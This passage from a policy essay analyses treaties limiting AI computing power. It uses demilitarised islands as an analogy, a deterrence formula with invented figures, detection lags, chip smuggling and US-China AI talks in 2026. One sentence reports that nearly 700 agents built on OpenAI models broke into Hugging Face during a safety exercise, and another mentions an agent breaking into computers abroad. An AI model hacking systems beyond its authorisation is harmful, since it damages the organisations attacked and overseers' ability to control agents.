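If a government would gain from breaking the limit, the condition for restraint is the one from the island game, δ^k ≥ (u − c)/d, where δ is how much a state values the next period compared with this one and k is the detection lag. The values in the table are all invented. The periods are months because AI develops quickly, and δ is 0.9. A government with that δ is very impatient, valuing a payoff a year away at only 28% of the same payoff today. It might be that impatient if it saw almost a one-in-ten chance each month that the agreement would collapse anyway.

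| Gain from a breach (u − c) | Denial value (d) | Ratio | Longest lag that restraint can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.3 | about 11 months |
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | about 6 months |
| 8 | 10 | 0.8 | about 2 months |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.95 | less than a month |
| 8 | 16 | 0.5 | about 6 months |

If a government's gain from a breach rises from 5 to 8 while its fear of the rival stays the same, the ratio of gain to fear rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the other states have two months to respond instead of six. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would have states update their registers of chips at least every 90 days. That would be frequent enough for a six-month window but too slow for a two-month one, in which cameras and inspectors would have to find the breach sooner.

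The lag also includes the time a rival needs to prepare its reply. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an AI data centre in the United States takes about 24 months from approval to its first running chips. A rival that had to build one before responding would be far too late at any ratio in the table, so it would have to restart training on chips it already had or disable the offender's. This is a reason to keep existing chips running at declared sites rather than destroy them, although the offender could then start just as quickly.

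The condition also assumes that the rival can still respond when the lag ends, which superintelligence might prevent. Suppose the ratio is 0.5, so that a six-month lag would normally be short enough, but a secret project would give its owner a decisive lead after four months. By the sixth month the rival could no longer do harm, so its threat would not deter the project. Greater patience would not help either, because a more patient government also values permanent dominance more. The rival would have to find the breach and respond within four months.

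A state's chance of secretly breaking the limits on computing power before other states can stop it depends heavily on how long the project takes. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of discovering the project each month, and the other states need two months to act. Inspectors must discover an eight-month project in its first six months to stop it in time, so it has about a 26% chance of succeeding. They must discover a four-month project in its first two months, so it has a 64% chance.

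Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about detection. They argue that other states would notice a lead that grew gradually and could interfere before it became decisive. They also expect a superintelligence project to need enormous new data centres, which would be visible by satellite. Satellite monitoring would be less useful once the data centres existed. A state could then break the agreement by running a different program on declared chips, and the building would look the same and use about as much power.

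### Differences that make compute harder to restrict

Better algorithms probably do the most damage to a regime of this kind, because they reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. A project that needed 100,000 H100 chips today would be hard to hide. If the computation needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling by two thirds each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the same project would need 1,000 chips in a little over four years and 100 in a little over six, by which time it would be hard to find.

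The pace of future progress is uncertain. If the requirement only halved each year, the same two points would come after about seven and ten years. Even at that slower rate, the computing power needed would eventually become too small to detect, a problem that Åland's regime, which covers a fixed territory, never had. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make their proposed ban harder to verify.

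Negotiators could lower the limits as algorithms improved. At the faster rate, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² after three years to keep banning the same models. States would have to give up more each year to keep the regime equally strict, while their need for AI might be growing.

Some chips are also easy to move. Brookings points out that smugglers could carry standalone chips such as Nvidia's H100 and H200, but that designs such as the Cerebras WSE-3 would be far harder to steal. An agreement could allow more computing power in forms that are hard to move, but it would still have to deal with the portable chips already in use.

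A state can also use chips outside its territory. To defend itself from an island, it would have to put something on or near the island, but its companies can rent a data centre on another continent. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, the American Commerce Department tried to restrict such rentals on 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that would let Chinese companies use more than roughly 330 of them. The draft agreement would require monitoring above 16 chips, so its inspectors would have to track much smaller rentals.

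A breach of limits on computing power could also be harder to undo, because a trained model can be kept and copied. Åland was demilitarised again after the Second World War, when troops left and engineers demolished the forts. But a state that trains a banned model and then returns its chips to lawful use still has the model. A brief breach could therefore do lasting damage, and it would be much harder to say that the regime had survived.

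The ease of copying a model can also discourage a breach. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival could steal a finished model and catch up at little cost, and note that secrets leaked to the Soviet Union even from the Manhattan Project. A government that expects its model to be stolen has less to gain from a secret project. But the theft would spread the banned model to another country.

Civilian and military users may also share a data centre. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find that arms control works best when a technology's military uses are easy to distinguish from its civilian ones and when armies and economies don't widely depend on it. Unlike a gun battery on an island, which meets both conditions, a data centre that serves hospitals, banks and an air force meets neither. Inspectors who visited the data centre might also learn a good deal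 about the air force.

Governments could reduce that risk by keeping the largest training clusters away from the chips that run military models, as Katzke and Futerman suggest. This might disrupt little, because Brookings explains that data centres answering queries work better near their users, while training depends much less on location. States could therefore gather large-scale training at a few inspected sites and leave most ordinary services where they are. But developers also use finished models in research on new ones, so inspectors could not ignore the other sites altogether.

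### Differences that make it easier

A state that left a compute agreement would soon want newer chips from its suppliers, whereas an army that has taken an island doesn't need anyone's permission to stay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made only 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, and they quote researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing: "No chip, no AI." The few countries that control the supply of advanced chips could therefore punish most offenders by refusing to sell to them, a form of outside enforcement that doesn't require an invasion.

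This advantage may not last. China has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014, according to the same estimates. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China was ordering few H200s because it wanted to build its own supply. He also thought China was many years behind. China evidently worries about losing access to a rival's chips, since it prefers its own weaker ones.

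The United States and China also each have data centres, so either could resume training if the other did, whereas only the owner of Svalbard or Åland can fortify it without invading. Åland's position off Finland's coast is fixed, but governments could put new data centres where inspectors have easy access and an attack would hurt few people.

Controlling the supply of chips would help enforcement most in the early years, before more countries can make their own. Better algorithms would weaken the limits only a little at first, but much more later. An agreement to limit computing power would therefore probably be strongest when it was new, so governments would have to use those years to develop better inspection or safer AI.

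### What governments had agreed by late 2026

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. The American name, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading because President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The Chinese text quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses the term "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording.

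On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither measure would limit how much compute a country has or what it trains.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree which incidents to report to each other, which might include an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Such reports could help prevent an accident from starting a war. They would do little to uncover a deliberate breach of a training limit, because the offender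 would have no reason to report itself.

After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi wanted the two countries to cooperate to keep AI under human control. This understanding would not limit how many data centres either government could build.

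Trump doesn't want broader restrictions. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he also said it needed watching. China accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security with the November rule on renting chips. It said the rule broke understandings between the two countries and promised to respond.

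American export controls may make a mutual limit less attractive to the United States. Suppose the United States would gain 6 by training without limits and suffer 10 if China did the same. The ratio of gain to harm is 0.6, so a mutual limit could hold. If export controls already prevent half of the harm, a mutual limit would spare the United States only 5. The ratio rises to 1.2, and the United States would prefer no limit. This fits Lippert and Becker's finding that the stronger side in European arms control rarely signed away its advantage.

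China's progress could make the controls less effective and so change that calculation. But Chris McGuire, a former American national security official quoted by VOA, says China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. If both governments expect to be in a stronger position later, each has a reason to hold out now. McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow.

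### Rules that could give way without breaking

Several demilitarised regimes survived a new defence need because their rules allowed exceptions. Egypt sent extra forces into Sinai with Israel's consent, and the Åland convention lets Finland defend the islands if someone attacks them. An agreement limiting computing power could copy some of these arrangements, though not all would work the same way.

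*Agreed exceptions* like those in Sinai would let a state exceed a limit for a stated purpose if its rival agreed. The most likely purpose is defence against a threat to both. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If agents like these became a general danger, China might consent to an American project to train a model that could stop them. But a model that can defend computer networks may also be good at attacking them, and the United States would still have it after the danger had passed. That would make this exception harder to accept than Egypt's extra battalions, which could be withdrawn.

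An *emergency clause* has the same problem. Finland can put troops on Åland during a war and remove them afterwards, but a state that trained a forbidden model in an emergency would keep what it had learned. A safer clause would let a state under attack run its existing models on more chips, put air defences around its data centres and move hardware away from the fighting, but would not permit larger training runs. After an attack like that of 1 March, for example, an owner could move its chips at once and report the new location within days, instead of giving the 14 days' notice the draft agreement requires.

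This would do more for a state that needed to protect its compute than for one that needed to catch up with a rival. A government that believed its rival was close to superintelligence would want what the clause forbade. The agreement would then depend on inspectors quickly showing that the belief was wrong, or on other states stopping the rival's project.

*Shared access* to advanced models, through jointly supervised data centres, would reduce states' need to train their own in secret. The models would have to be nearly as good as those a state could build by cheating, and access would have to continue during disputes. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' warning about foreign providers also applies here, and Brookings adds that a country gains leverage over others by hosting their data centres.

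Each member could keep approved models on its own inspected chips and receive updates from the shared sites. A member that lost access to those sites in a crisis would still have a slightly outdated model. But local copies would be easier to steal or misuse, so the most dangerous models would have to stay at the shared sites, and these are probably the ones a frightened government would want most.
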